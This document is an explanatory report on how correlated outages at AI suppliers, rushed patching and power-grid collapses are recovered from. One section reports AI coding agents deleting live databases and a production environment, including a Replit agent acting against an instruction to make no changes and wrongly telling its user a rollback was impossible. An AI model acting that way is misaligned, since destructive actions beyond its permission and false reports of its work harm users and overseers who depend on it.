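One smaller failure seems especially relevant to AI. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but legitimate users still couldn't get in because a subsystem holding account information returned invalid responses. The site could bypass the subsystem only if it didn't respond at all. A bank could easily make the same mistake with an AI fraud filter. Its software might switch to a backup when the filter stops responding, but keep using the filter when it responds promptly and wrongly blocks everyone's wages.

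### How often AI suppliers fail

AI companies often have short outages. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected incident reports from 17 model suppliers between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu counted 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted one to 24 hours.

| Supplier | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
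| xAI | 61 | 234 | 3.8 hours |
| Google | 37 | 218 | 5.9 hours |
| Chinese suppliers | 96 | 286 | 3.0 hours |

In most of these disruptions, some requests failed while others got through. A supplier that reports its problems openly also looks worse in this table than one that doesn't. Wu limited the main analysis to incidents of up to 24 hours, so the averages can't show how long the worst outages last. This limit excluded 18 longer incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, which affected administrative and compliance functions.

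PYMNTS's *Anthropic Outage Shows AI Is Straining the Digital Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude was available about 98% of the time over the 90 days to 30 April 2026, which means about 43 hours of downtime. The traditional target for critical digital services is 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. Outages also seem to be getting more frequent. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* cites an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of user complaints about four AI apps. Days with more than ten times an app's usual number of complaints rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

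Wu found that 95% of suppliers' status reports give no root cause. In the reports that do, the cause was a problem at a cloud company in 27% of cases, a change to software or settings in 20% and too little capacity in 19%. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), based on incidents at Microsoft, also identifies infrastructure as the main cause. A supplier can undo its own bad change, but if the fault is at its cloud company, it has to wait for that company to fix it.

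Anthropic fixed its outage of 23 November 2026 fairly quickly. The outage began at 09:50 UTC, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a log by the independent monitoring site IsAIDownNow. Anthropic announced eight minutes later that it had identified the cause, and ten minutes after that it announced that it had installed a fix. The site recorded problems for another hour, until 11:08. The errors affected at least five Claude models at once, so a customer that kept a second Claude model as a backup would have gained little.

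Other repairs took several attempts. Digital Trends' *Anthropic’s Claude is having a major breakdown today* describes an outage in which Anthropic first restored most existing chats, but a second fault stopped people from signing in. The company advised those already signed in not to sign out. According to Newsbricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026), Anthropic fixed a login problem on 13 November 2026, during a separate disruption at Microsoft, and then reported new errors later that day.

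### What customers lost

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied share trading during ChatGPT outages. They found that trading volume fell significantly, especially for companies with recent news, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Prices also moved less, which suggests that some informed investors were waiting for their usual tool. Slower trading does little harm on an ordinary day, but it could do more during a crash if the investors who stopped trading would otherwise have bought.

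Wu compared the outage data with trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by about a third. It was down by a similar amount two days later and may have rebounded on the third day. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so developers had not caught up by then, though the uncertainty range runs from almost no loss to about 31%. In hourly data, the fall was clear during OpenAI's outages but not when all suppliers were combined.

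Programs already in use kept making the most common kinds of trades at their normal rate. These programs have to act within milliseconds, and a request to a language model takes seconds, so they don't call one before each trade. A bank that uses AI only to write its payment software could probably still process payments, though updates to the software would be delayed. A bank that uses a supplier's model to approve each payment would have to stop payments or approve them without that check.

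AI agents can lose work halfway through a task. During a Claude outage in August 2026, a user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* warned that people who had left agents running overnight would find their work undone in the morning. An unfinished report is only an annoyance, but an agent that stops after taking money from one account and before adding it to another leaves an error in the books, unless the bank's software completes or cancels both steps together.

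### When everyone switches at once

A customer with contracts at two suppliers can avoid most outages if the suppliers fail independently. By Wu's totals, disruptions of at least an hour took up about 5% of the time at Anthropic, or some 460 hours a year, and slightly more at OpenAI. If the two were independent, their disruptions would overlap for only about 25 hours a year. The registry gives some support for independence, since only one disruption was under way in at least four fifths of the hours that had any.

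*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which classifies 156 serious incidents in services that run language models, recommends automatically switching to working capacity as a fast way to recover. It is unclear how many customers can do this. Wu couldn't observe whether developers changed supplier during an outage, but the fall in new trading programs suggests that many didn't, or didn't do so quickly enough.

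Switching suppliers works best when few other customers do it. Suppose supplier A answers 50 million requests an hour, B 30 million and C 20 million, and B and C could each handle 25% more. A fails, and all its customers switch to B, which now receives 80 million requests an hour but can answer only 37.5 million. If B treats all customers alike, it answers about 47% of their requests, so its original customers, who had no problem before the switch, now get no answer to more than half of theirs. The market as a whole answers 57.5 million requests an hour, only 7.5 million more than if nobody had switched.

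Automatic retries make this worse. If each customer's software sends a request up to four times before giving up, B receives about 256 million attempts an hour, nearly seven times what it can answer. B might then get stuck as EC2 did, leaving only C. B can prevent this by limiting how many requests it accepts from newcomers, but then A's customers can't use their backup when they need it. A bank could pay B to reserve capacity for it, but it would have to pay even in months without an outage.

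There is little direct evidence that customers leaving a failed AI supplier overload another one. On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages, and press reports suggested that people leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two. None of the companies confirmed this. Heavy use can cause outages even when customers aren't switching suppliers. GitHub, where many programmers store their code, attributed its poor reliability in spring 2026 mainly to rapid growth in software development by AI agents, according to PYMNTS.

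### Why another model may not do the same job

Even if the second supplier has enough capacity, its model may not do the same job. For example, a bank might block every payment that its model scores above 80 for fraud risk. Suppose 0.5% of honest payments score above 80 on the usual model and 4% do on the replacement. At a million honest payments an hour, the bank would block 40,000 of them instead of 5,000. The replacement may rank payments by risk just as well but give higher scores. The bank could then choose a new threshold, but only after testing the model on past payments, which is hard to do well during an outage.

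Other differences take time to fix. The replacement may format its answers in a way the bank's software can't read, or respond differently to the same instructions. If the bank fine-tuned the first model, it usually can't take that version to another supplier. An agent may need new permissions, and the bank's lawyers may not have approved sending customer data to the new company. A simple non-AI rule could be a better temporary substitute than a powerful but untested model. For example, the bank could let through all payments below a certain size to people the customer has paid before.

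### When an AI tool makes the faulty change

Confirmed outages in which an AI tool made the damaging change are rare, and the known ones are small. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out and had told it to make no changes. Lemkin tried a rollback despite messages from the agent that it was impossible, and it worked.

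On 25 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored alongside it. Rental companies use PocketOS's software to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that people were arriving to collect vehicles while the rental companies had no record of who they were, according to PYMNTS. He said the problems lasted more than 30 hours.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed employees, that an AWS service had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes. The tool had reportedly chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon instead blamed human error, specifically overly broad access permissions, and said any other tool could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which shows customers their spending,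 in one region. The two accounts are compatible, since a tool can make a destructive change only if somebody has given it permission to. Nobody has linked Kiro to the much larger AWS outage of October 2025.

None of these was a correlated failure, because each agent damaged one organisation's system. But thousands of companies use the same coding tools, which could put a similar mistake into many programs. Those mistakes would probably appear on different days, unless they shared a trigger, such as a particular date. If they all appeared at once, there would be no single update to withdraw, so each company would have to find and correct the mistake in its own code.

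### What decided the repair time

| Case | First fault corrected | Service back | What took the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | after 78 minutes | 97% of installations after almost six days | repairing machines by hand |
| AWS, 2025 | after 2 hours 37 minutes | after 14.5 hours, some databases after 28 | queues in dependent services |
| Claude, 23 November 2026 | after 18 minutes | after 78 minutes | errors that continued after the fix |

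All three suppliers found and corrected the first fault quickly. After that, repair time depended mostly on whether they could reach the broken systems remotely and how many other services had to restart or catch up. A failure at many companies at once also creates a shortage of people to help. CrowdStrike sent staff to its customers, but no supplier employs enough engineers to visit every customer on the same day.

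A faulty AI model in a data centre should be closer to the Claude case if it just stops answering. If it gives wrong answers that customers' software acts on, replacing the model doesn't undo those actions. In the invented holiday error, the largest bank handles a million payments an hour. If its model had been wrong for 78 minutes, the length of time CrowdStrike's file was in circulation, the bank would have 1.3 million decisions to review. Software could probably sort out most of them. If 1% needed five minutes of a person's attention, that would still take about 1,100 hours, or a week for 27 people, and the other nine banks would be looking for extra staff at the same time.

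## Were the American outages of November 2026 a correlated failure caused by AI?

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple all had serious technical failures. Officials said the failures were unrelated. Unnamed sources told a newspaper that organisations had been rushing to install software patches because AI models were finding so many security flaws.

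The published evidence partly supports the patching explanation for the NSA, is inconclusive for Chase, Apple and United, and is mostly against the explanation for Microsoft and the FAA. Nobody has shown that an AI system broke down or made a damaging change in any of the six cases. The outages could have come so close together by chance, but how likely that is depends on how often such outages normally happen, which nobody has measured.

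### Six failures in six days

| Organisation | Start | Back in service | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November, 16:20 UTC | after almost 24 hours; incident closed after 36 | old software defect, extra traffic and missing servers |
| FAA | 13 November, about 3:30 p.m. Eastern | after about 4 hours 45 minutes | router installation |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November, morning | by about 6:30 p.m. Eastern | software bug |
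| United Airlines | 16 November | after more than 90 minutes | none given |
| NSA internal network | 17 November | not fully restored that evening | scheduled maintenance |
| Apple | 17 November, 4:45 p.m. GMT | sign-in after 4.5 hours, all consumer services after six | internal update |

The Microsoft outage began in gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to email and other services. A fix that Microsoft had installed on these servers in July contained a defect. Under certain kinds of traffic, it made tasks inside Windows interfere with one another until the server ran out of resources and stopped responding. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that Microsoft's tests missed this because they used different traffic and less powerful machines.

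The defect did no harm for more than three months. Then, about 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14% of that gateway's servers were already out of use, so each of the others had about 16% more work even without Teams. When American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to fail, and Microsoft's systems sent the failed servers' requests to those that still worked. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each server would have received five times its normal share.

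Restarting the servers didn't help at first, because the backlog of requests overwhelmed them again, much as happened at AWS in 2025. Microsoft's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly undo a change from July, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the older code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. Microsoft also extended the time its email service keeps trying to deliver delayed messages from the normal 24 hours to 48, and found no business messages permanently lost. The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

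On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights in the United States. The FAA stopped all departures nationwide, which it had done only once since the attacks of September 2001. All of the about 3,500 aircraft in the air at the time landed safely, according to UA.News (2026). Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., but many planes and crews were in the wrong places, and airlines kept cancelling flights over the weekend.

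The published figures for cancelled flights measure different things. IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down as FAA, Airline and Bank Outages* gives the FAA's figure of about 12,462, which covers 13 November alone and includes cancellations for other reasons. Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* attributes more than 16,000 cancellations to the FAA outage but doesn't give the dates. iXBT's *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026) attributes more than 20,000 to the whole series of failures, citing the Wall Street Journal. None of these figures excludes flights that airlines would have cancelled anyway.

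On Monday 16 November a software bug slowed payments at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. Customers of other banks complained too, but they were probably noticing the effects of the Chase outage. At the peak, Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints, had about 4,810 about Chase, over 2,000 about Bank of America and over 1,000 about Wells Fargo. A payment between two banks needs both of them to work, so a Wells Fargo customer waiting for money from Chase would see the delay in her Wells Fargo account and might well blame Wells Fargo. According to IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*, U.S. Bank and PNC denied any direct impact on their own systems, and Capital One said it was operating normally.

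CityNews' *Apple joins a parade of technology hiccups in recent days* (2026) reports that United's failure on the same day lasted more than 90 minutes. The failure affected programs that flight crews use to plan routes, check the weather and manage crews. United said there was no sign of an attack but didn't say what had gone wrong.

On Tuesday the NSA acknowledged a "temporary degradation" of its classified internal network. It first told staff to arrive late, then to work normally, but by that night it had closed its headquarters to most of them, so the first repair apparently didn't last. Apple had its outage the same day. The Straits Times' *Apple works to fix systems after update caused internal, retail and iCloud* reports that many employees couldn't sign in to internal systems for hours and that Apple's internal website for tracking outages also went down. Without such a tool, engineers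 have to find out what is broken before they can start repairing it.

### The rush to patch

The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA, in private talks with members of Congress, had blamed the outages on rushed patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the report relied on three unnamed people who knew about the talks. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were trying to install many patches at once. The official also said this was more than the systems were built for, according to The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости*.

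There were certainly more patches. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Інше ТВ's *Штучний інтелект міг опосередковано спровокувати серію масштабних IT-збоїв у США* (2026) reports that the next update, on 10 November, fixed more than 1,200. The first outage came two days later. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws exposed by Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is very good at finding them.

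On 7 April, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs together to warn them about Mythos, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Waiting to patch is dangerous because attackers can use AI to study a newly announced flaw and exploit it before every bank has installed the fix. Moneywise warned bank customers that they might face temporary outages while banks secured their systems, and *Banks Rush to Patch IT Vulnerabilities Exposed by Mythos AI* (2026) made a similar prediction in May. Neither warning was specific enough to test, but they show that people had considered security work as a possible cause of outages before the November outages happened.

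The explanation fits some of the outages much better than others, and it fits the NSA's best. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that the agency had been patching serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems had not come back up afterwards. In the remarks quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage*, he says the flaws were discovered the previous month but does not attribute the discovery to AI. The network may also have been fragile already. Kiss 104 FM's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026) reports that a source told the New York Times it had been unstable for weeks.

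An FBI official traced the Chase fault to software the bank had released earlier that Monday, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the bank outages as well as the NSA's. Chase has mentioned only a bug and hasn't said whether the release contained new features, security patches or both. Apple blamed an "internal update" but didn't specify which system it had updated, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay*.

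Microsoft said that its outage did not involve AI agents. That alone is weak evidence that AI played no part, because AI could still have found the flaws that people were rushing to fix. The timing is better evidence, since a rush in November can't have introduced faulty code that Microsoft had installed gradually over several weeks in the summer.

The reason the servers were missing is not fully clear. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a Microsoft executive who blamed "an unrelated issue from the previous day", which would be the day after the November patches came out. El Cronista says the servers were offline for maintenance. If that maintenance included urgent patching, the rush to patch would have contributed a little to the outage, but there is no evidence that it did.

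Even people who blame patching disagree about whether the danger will pass. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair their older software. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode expects better AI models to keep finding new flaws, according to iXBT. If Calvin is right, organisations will always need to patch quickly, so hiring contractors for a few months won't be enough.

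### What happened in Arkansas

The FAA outage started at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was replacing a copper line with fibre-optic cable. A new router there began flooding the FAA's network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Older equipment couldn't handle them, and the problem spread to control centres across the country.

On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said the change from copper to fibre had made it worse. The next day the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that a technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). Bedford said the technician came back on 13 November and had trouble again, because the fibre line had a fault he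 didn't know about. He forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and that nobody had monitored the network properly. He also admitted that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the router, had already said the device worked as the installer had configured it.

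These accounts are mostly compatible. Incompatible routers would explain why a flood was possible. The faulty line and the forced installation would explain why it started that day, and poor monitoring would explain why it got so far. The disagreement is largely about who is to blame. Bedford's analysis is still preliminary, according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, which says it will cooperate but disputes Duffy's claim that it failed to hand over test logs.

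Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without any problems, WSOC-TV reports, but that record doesn't rule out a failure rate of a few percent. If 4% of installations caused a flood, there would still be about a 6% chance of 68 in a row without one.

None of these explanations involves AI or a security patch. The technician may have been in a hurry, but he was replacing an old line, and his first attempt came more than three weeks before the outage. Even if AI-driven patching caused some of the November failures, it probably didn't cause the one that grounded thousands of flights.

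### How a shared deadline makes separate systems fail

The officials who called the outages unconnected and the sources who blamed a rush to patch could both be right. Each outage could have its own fault and need its own repair, yet the failures could still be correlated because news of the flaws had led every organisation to change its systems in the same few weeks. That news would be the common cause, even if the organisations shared no supplier, model or data source. A false news report set off trading programs in a somewhat similar way in 2013, but the news of the flaws is true, and people are reacting to it rather than programs.

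A simple calculation shows how much urgent patching could raise the chance of several large outages in the same six days. Suppose there are 200 organisations whose failure would make national news. In a normal six-day period, each makes ten changes to its systems, and one change in 10,000 causes a large outage. That gives an average of 0.2 outages every six days, or about 12 a year. Now suppose urgent patches raise the number of changes to 50 per organisation, and hurried testing makes each change twice as likely to cause an outage. The average rises to two outages every six days, and the chance of at least four in the same six days rises from about one in 18,000 to one in seven.

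All of these numbers are invented, and the real increase in risk could be much smaller. An eightfold rise in the flaws Microsoft fixes doesn't mean eight times as many installations, because Microsoft bundles many fixes into one monthly update. A bigger bundle changes more code and could break more things, but nobody has published a figure for how much riskier it is. The surge in fixes also began well before November. If it was causing outages, they should have been unusually frequent all autumn, particularly after Microsoft's record update in October.

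Recovery from this kind of correlated failure should be easier in one respect, because each organisation can repair its own systems without waiting for a supplier that is also helping everyone else. The Chase engineers, for example, didn't have to wait for Apple. But rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw it closed, at a time when attackers may already know about it. A bank could restore payments in ten minutes and then have to choose between staying exposed and reinstalling the patch that caused the outage.

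### Could it have been coincidence?

If large outages happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any six-day window follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of λ outages per window, the probability of exactly k is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. At 12 large outages a year, λ is 12 × 6/365, or about 0.2. The probabilities of zero, one, two and three outages add up to 99.995%, which leaves a 0.005% chance of four or more.

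A cautious count of the November outages is four: Microsoft, the FAA, Chase and Apple. It leaves out United, whose outage was short, and the NSA, whose trouble "probably would not be reported" "outside our current context", according to Beth Sanner, a former senior intelligence official quoted by Kiss 104 FM.

But 0.005% is the chance for one window chosen in advance, and people picked out 12 to 17 November because the outages were bunched together. They would have noticed a similar bunch in March. The last column therefore shows how often a year would contain any such window, using a standard approximation.

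| Large outages a year | Four or more in one given six-day window | Four or more in some six-day window during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.005% | about 1% |
| 20 | 0.04% | about 7% |
| 40 | 0.46% | about 56% |

If there are 12 large outages a year, a cluster like this would happen by chance about once in 85 years, and it would be reasonable to suspect a shared cause. But if there are 40 a year, chance alone would produce such a cluster in more than half of all years.

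There is no agreed list of large outages, so we can't say which row is right. Microsoft alone had several incidents in January 2026, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*. Suped's *microsoft 365 outage disrupts exchange online mail flow* (2026) describes another that lasted from 31 August to 3 September. Outages have clustered before, too. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* covers a failure of Microsoft's cloud about a week after the AWS outage of October 2025. FOX Business' *Customers at major US banks hit with deposit delays* reports an earlier case in which deposits went missing at several large American banks on the same day, after a processing fault at a shared clearing house. If all of these count as large, 40 a year looks more plausible than 12.

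Whether the six November outages were an unusual cluster depends partly on a judgment about how serious an outage must be to count, and anyone who chooses that threshold after seeing the outages can get almost any answer. A nationwide ground stop is extremely rare, and if only failures of that size count, November had one and there is no cluster to explain. With a lower threshold, all six count, and perhaps also the problems that Marriott's hotel booking system and the National Weather Service had that week, but so do many more outages from the rest of the year. If there were 100 such outages a year, at least six would fall within some six-day window by chance in about three years out of four.

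The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. Outages often follow system changes, which are more common on some days than on others. Many American companies avoid changing their systems around Thanksgiving and the Christmas shopping season, so they have a reason to finish work in early and middle November. That would bunch outages together even without AI. Reporters and customers were also paying closer attention after the first two failures. Downdetector would have recorded complaints about Apple in any week, but other news might have kept them out of the headlines.

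Even if the true base rate were low, the calculation would only show that the outages were unlikely to be independent. It couldn't distinguish a rush to patch AI-found flaws from a rush to finish before a holiday.

### Which records would settle it

The most useful evidence would be each organisation's change log, which records who altered which system and when. An investigator would first check whether a change triggered each outage and whether that change fixed a security flaw. If it did, they would check who or what found the flaw, how long the organisation took to install the patch and which of its usual tests it skipped. The patching explanation would be much stronger if the logs showed that Chase and Apple had both shortened their testing to install fixes for flaws that an AI model had found.

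Logs from the failed systems aren't enough, though, because thousands of other organisations may have patched just as quickly without any trouble. Suppose an investigator finds 1,000 similar organisations, half of which installed the November patches within three days and half of which waited two weeks. If the fast half had ten outages in those two weeks and the slow half had two, chance would be a poor explanation, because with equal risk at least ten of the 12 would fall in the fast half only about 2% of the time. Patching speed might still not be the cause, since organisations that patch quickly may differ in other ways, such as having more systems to patch.

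Few of these records are public. Microsoft has published a detailed report on its own outage, and the inspector general's investigation may produce a similar report on the FAA outage. Chase, United and Apple have released only short statements, and the NSA's logs are presumably classified. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body that could have compared the cases, has no members.

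## How is a collapsed power grid restarted, and what would AI change?

Most power stations need electricity from the grid before they can produce any, so a rollback can't restore a grid that has collapsed. Engineers begin with the few stations that can start alone and rebuild the grid around them. They have done this after several very large blackouts, usually within a day or two. Nobody has shown that an AI system caused any of those blackouts, so they are good evidence about restarting a grid but only indirect evidence about recovering from a blackout caused by AI.

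### Why a grid collapses

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. Operators monitor this balance by measuring the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz), in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers use more power than the stations produce, the turbines slow down and the frequency falls.

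Heavy spinning turbines slow this fall by giving up some of their stored energy. Engineers express that energy, called inertia, as the number of seconds for which it could supply the grid's full rated power. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives a range of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal at the time of their April 2025 blackout. If a grid with frequency f and inertia H suddenly loses a share p of its power, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of pf/(2H). With p = 10%, f = 50 Hz and H = 2.5 seconds, that is 1 Hz per second.

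European grids start cutting off customers automatically at 49 Hz, so in this example the first cuts would come after about one second. Other power stations also raise their output automatically, but the full effect can take up to 30 seconds, according to *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025).

Voltage has to stay within limits too. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Long lines that carry little electricity produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Many power stations, and devices called shunt reactors, can absorb reactive power and bring the voltage down.

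Lines and power stations have protective relays, which disconnect them when the current, voltage or frequency could damage them. Each disconnection protects one piece of equipment but shifts load onto the rest, which may then disconnect as well. Microsoft's servers failed in much the same way in November 2026. But the relays that spread a blackout also make a quick recovery possible, because they leave most of the equipment intact.

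### How a black start works

A black start is the restart of a grid without electricity from outside it. Coal-fired power stations are poorly suited to this because their pumps, fans and conveyors can need up to a tenth of the station's output. A hydroelectric plant only needs enough power to open its water gates and magnetise its generator. A battery can start a small diesel generator to supply that power, and water flowing through the open gates then turns the turbines.

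Operators then connect the plant to a larger power station nearby, which uses the electricity to run its own pumps and start up. The line between them has no customers on it yet and produces reactive power. If the small plant can't absorb enough of it, the voltage rises until a relay disconnects the line, and the operators have to try again.

The new grid also needs some customers, because demand helps the generators run steadily, but connecting too many at once would slow the turbines. In Spain in 2025, distribution companies could at first add only 25 or 50 megawatts (MW) at a time, according to Ortiz Noval in *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, an account from the electricity company Endesa. Fifty megawatts was 0.2% of Spain's normal demand that day, but it would be almost a third of the output of Castelo de Bode, a 159 MW hydroelectric plant that helped restart Portugal's grid. The demand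 added at each step is also hard to predict, because after several hours without power, all the refrigerators and air conditioners in a district start at once, and the district can draw far more power than usual.

Operators usually build several of these small grids, called islands, at the same time and then join them. Before connecting two islands, they have to match the frequency, voltage and timing of the cycles. A bad match could send a surge through both islands and damage the generators.

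Restarting a grid is much faster with help from a neighbouring grid that is still working. Suppose operators can increase the demand they serve by a quarter every 20 minutes. Starting from a single 50 MW plant, they need 28 steps, or more than nine hours, to reach 25,000 MW. If a neighbouring country can supply 2,000 MW, they need 12 steps, or four hours. Real restarts are much less regular, but a correlated failure could remove this advantage by bringing down the neighbour's grid too, and both countries would then have to start from their own small plants.

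### August 2003: an alarm failure that nobody noticed

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US–Canadian task force spent months reconstructing the sequence of events and found that software failures had played an important part.

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working. The control room's screens still displayed information, but they no longer warned the operators when a line failed. Within 40 minutes, the main alarm server had failed. Its backup had failed too, probably because it took over the same stalled program. Technicians had restarted the servers by 3:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the technicians didn't ask the operators about them.

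Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, though none was carrying more than its rated load. FirstEnergy had not cut back the trees enough. Each failure put more load on the remaining lines. Other companies phoned to ask about problems, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and thought their grid was fine. The regional coordinator should have noticed, but it was having trouble with its own monitoring software. An engineer had fixed a fault in the software earlier and then forgotten to turn its automatic updates back on.

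The task force concluded that operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but the operators didn't know they needed to. At 4:05 another important line disconnected, and over the next seven minutes or so the failures spread to New York and Ontario. The grid lost 61,800 MW of demand, and 265 power plants shut down.

Part of western New York kept its power, mainly from large hydroelectric plants, and operators restored the rest of the grid from there. New York City had its power back after about 29 hours, but some parts of the United States waited four days. Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week, partly because many of its nuclear reactors had shut down. After a shutdown, xenon gas builds up in a reactor and absorbs neutrons, which can prevent a restart for a day or more. A later study estimated that about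 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the blackout.

The programming error that froze the alarms in 2003 was hard to reproduce, and programmers took weeks to find it. The power was back long before then, because the faulty program had only hidden the problem from the operators and had not damaged the grid. An AI tool that sorts alarms or summarizes the state of the grid could fail in a similar way, and the failure might be harder to notice because a language model can keep producing plausible but wrong summaries. No published investigation has found that this kind of AI failure contributed to a blackout.

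### April 2025: a collapse in half a minute

FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour in which they could have acted, but the last stage of Spain's blackout on 28 April 2025 lasted about 30 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, summarizes an expert panel's findings in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel had 49 members and was chaired by engineers from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected. It blamed many interacting factors, most involving voltage.

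Just after noon, power and frequency on the Spanish grid began to swing. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), the operators calmed the swings partly by reducing exports to France and connecting 11 more lines in Spain. Both actions left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. The voltage was still within the permitted range, but closer to the level at which relays would disconnect power stations.

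Many solar and wind plants made this worse because they ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced, whatever the local voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that at a typical setting a plant absorbs about 0.2 MVAr of reactive power for each MW it produces. In the 48 seconds after 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed about 100 MVAr less reactive power when the grid needed them to absorb more.

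At 12:32:57 a relay near Granada disconnected a transformer that was delivering 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr. The voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. Relays at some plants measured the voltage on their own side of the transformer, where it could be higher, so the control room's readings could look acceptable while a plant was about to disconnect. About 20 seconds later, plants near Badajoz that were supplying 725 MW disconnected, and others in five provinces followed almost immediately. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants.

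By 12:33:19 the frequency was falling and the peninsula's grid was no longer synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Automatic systems cut off customers in Spain and Portugal, but this didn't stop the collapse, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides by the expert panel. Cutting off customers corrects a shortage of power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further. The lines to France and Morocco disconnected, and the blackout was complete by 12:33:29, according to Digital Substation. Spain had lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW.

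Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed power stations for not controlling the voltage as required, while the power companies blamed Red Eléctrica for not having enough suitable plants running. The panel's findings support some criticism of both. Sources also disagree about inertia. *Rethinking the green power grid* argues that voltage problems started the blackout but frequency disturbances spread it, so stability needs more attention as solar and wind power grow. The panel concluded that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain in step with Europe. These claims are about different stages of the blackout, but the panel's is more useful for deciding what would have prevented it.

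### Restarting Spain and Portugal

The French grid was still working, and within ten minutes of the blackout it was supplying a substation in northern Spain. The table shows the rest of the restart.

| Central European time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:43 | France supplies the Hernani substation in northern Spain |
| 13:04 | The line from Morocco is live again |
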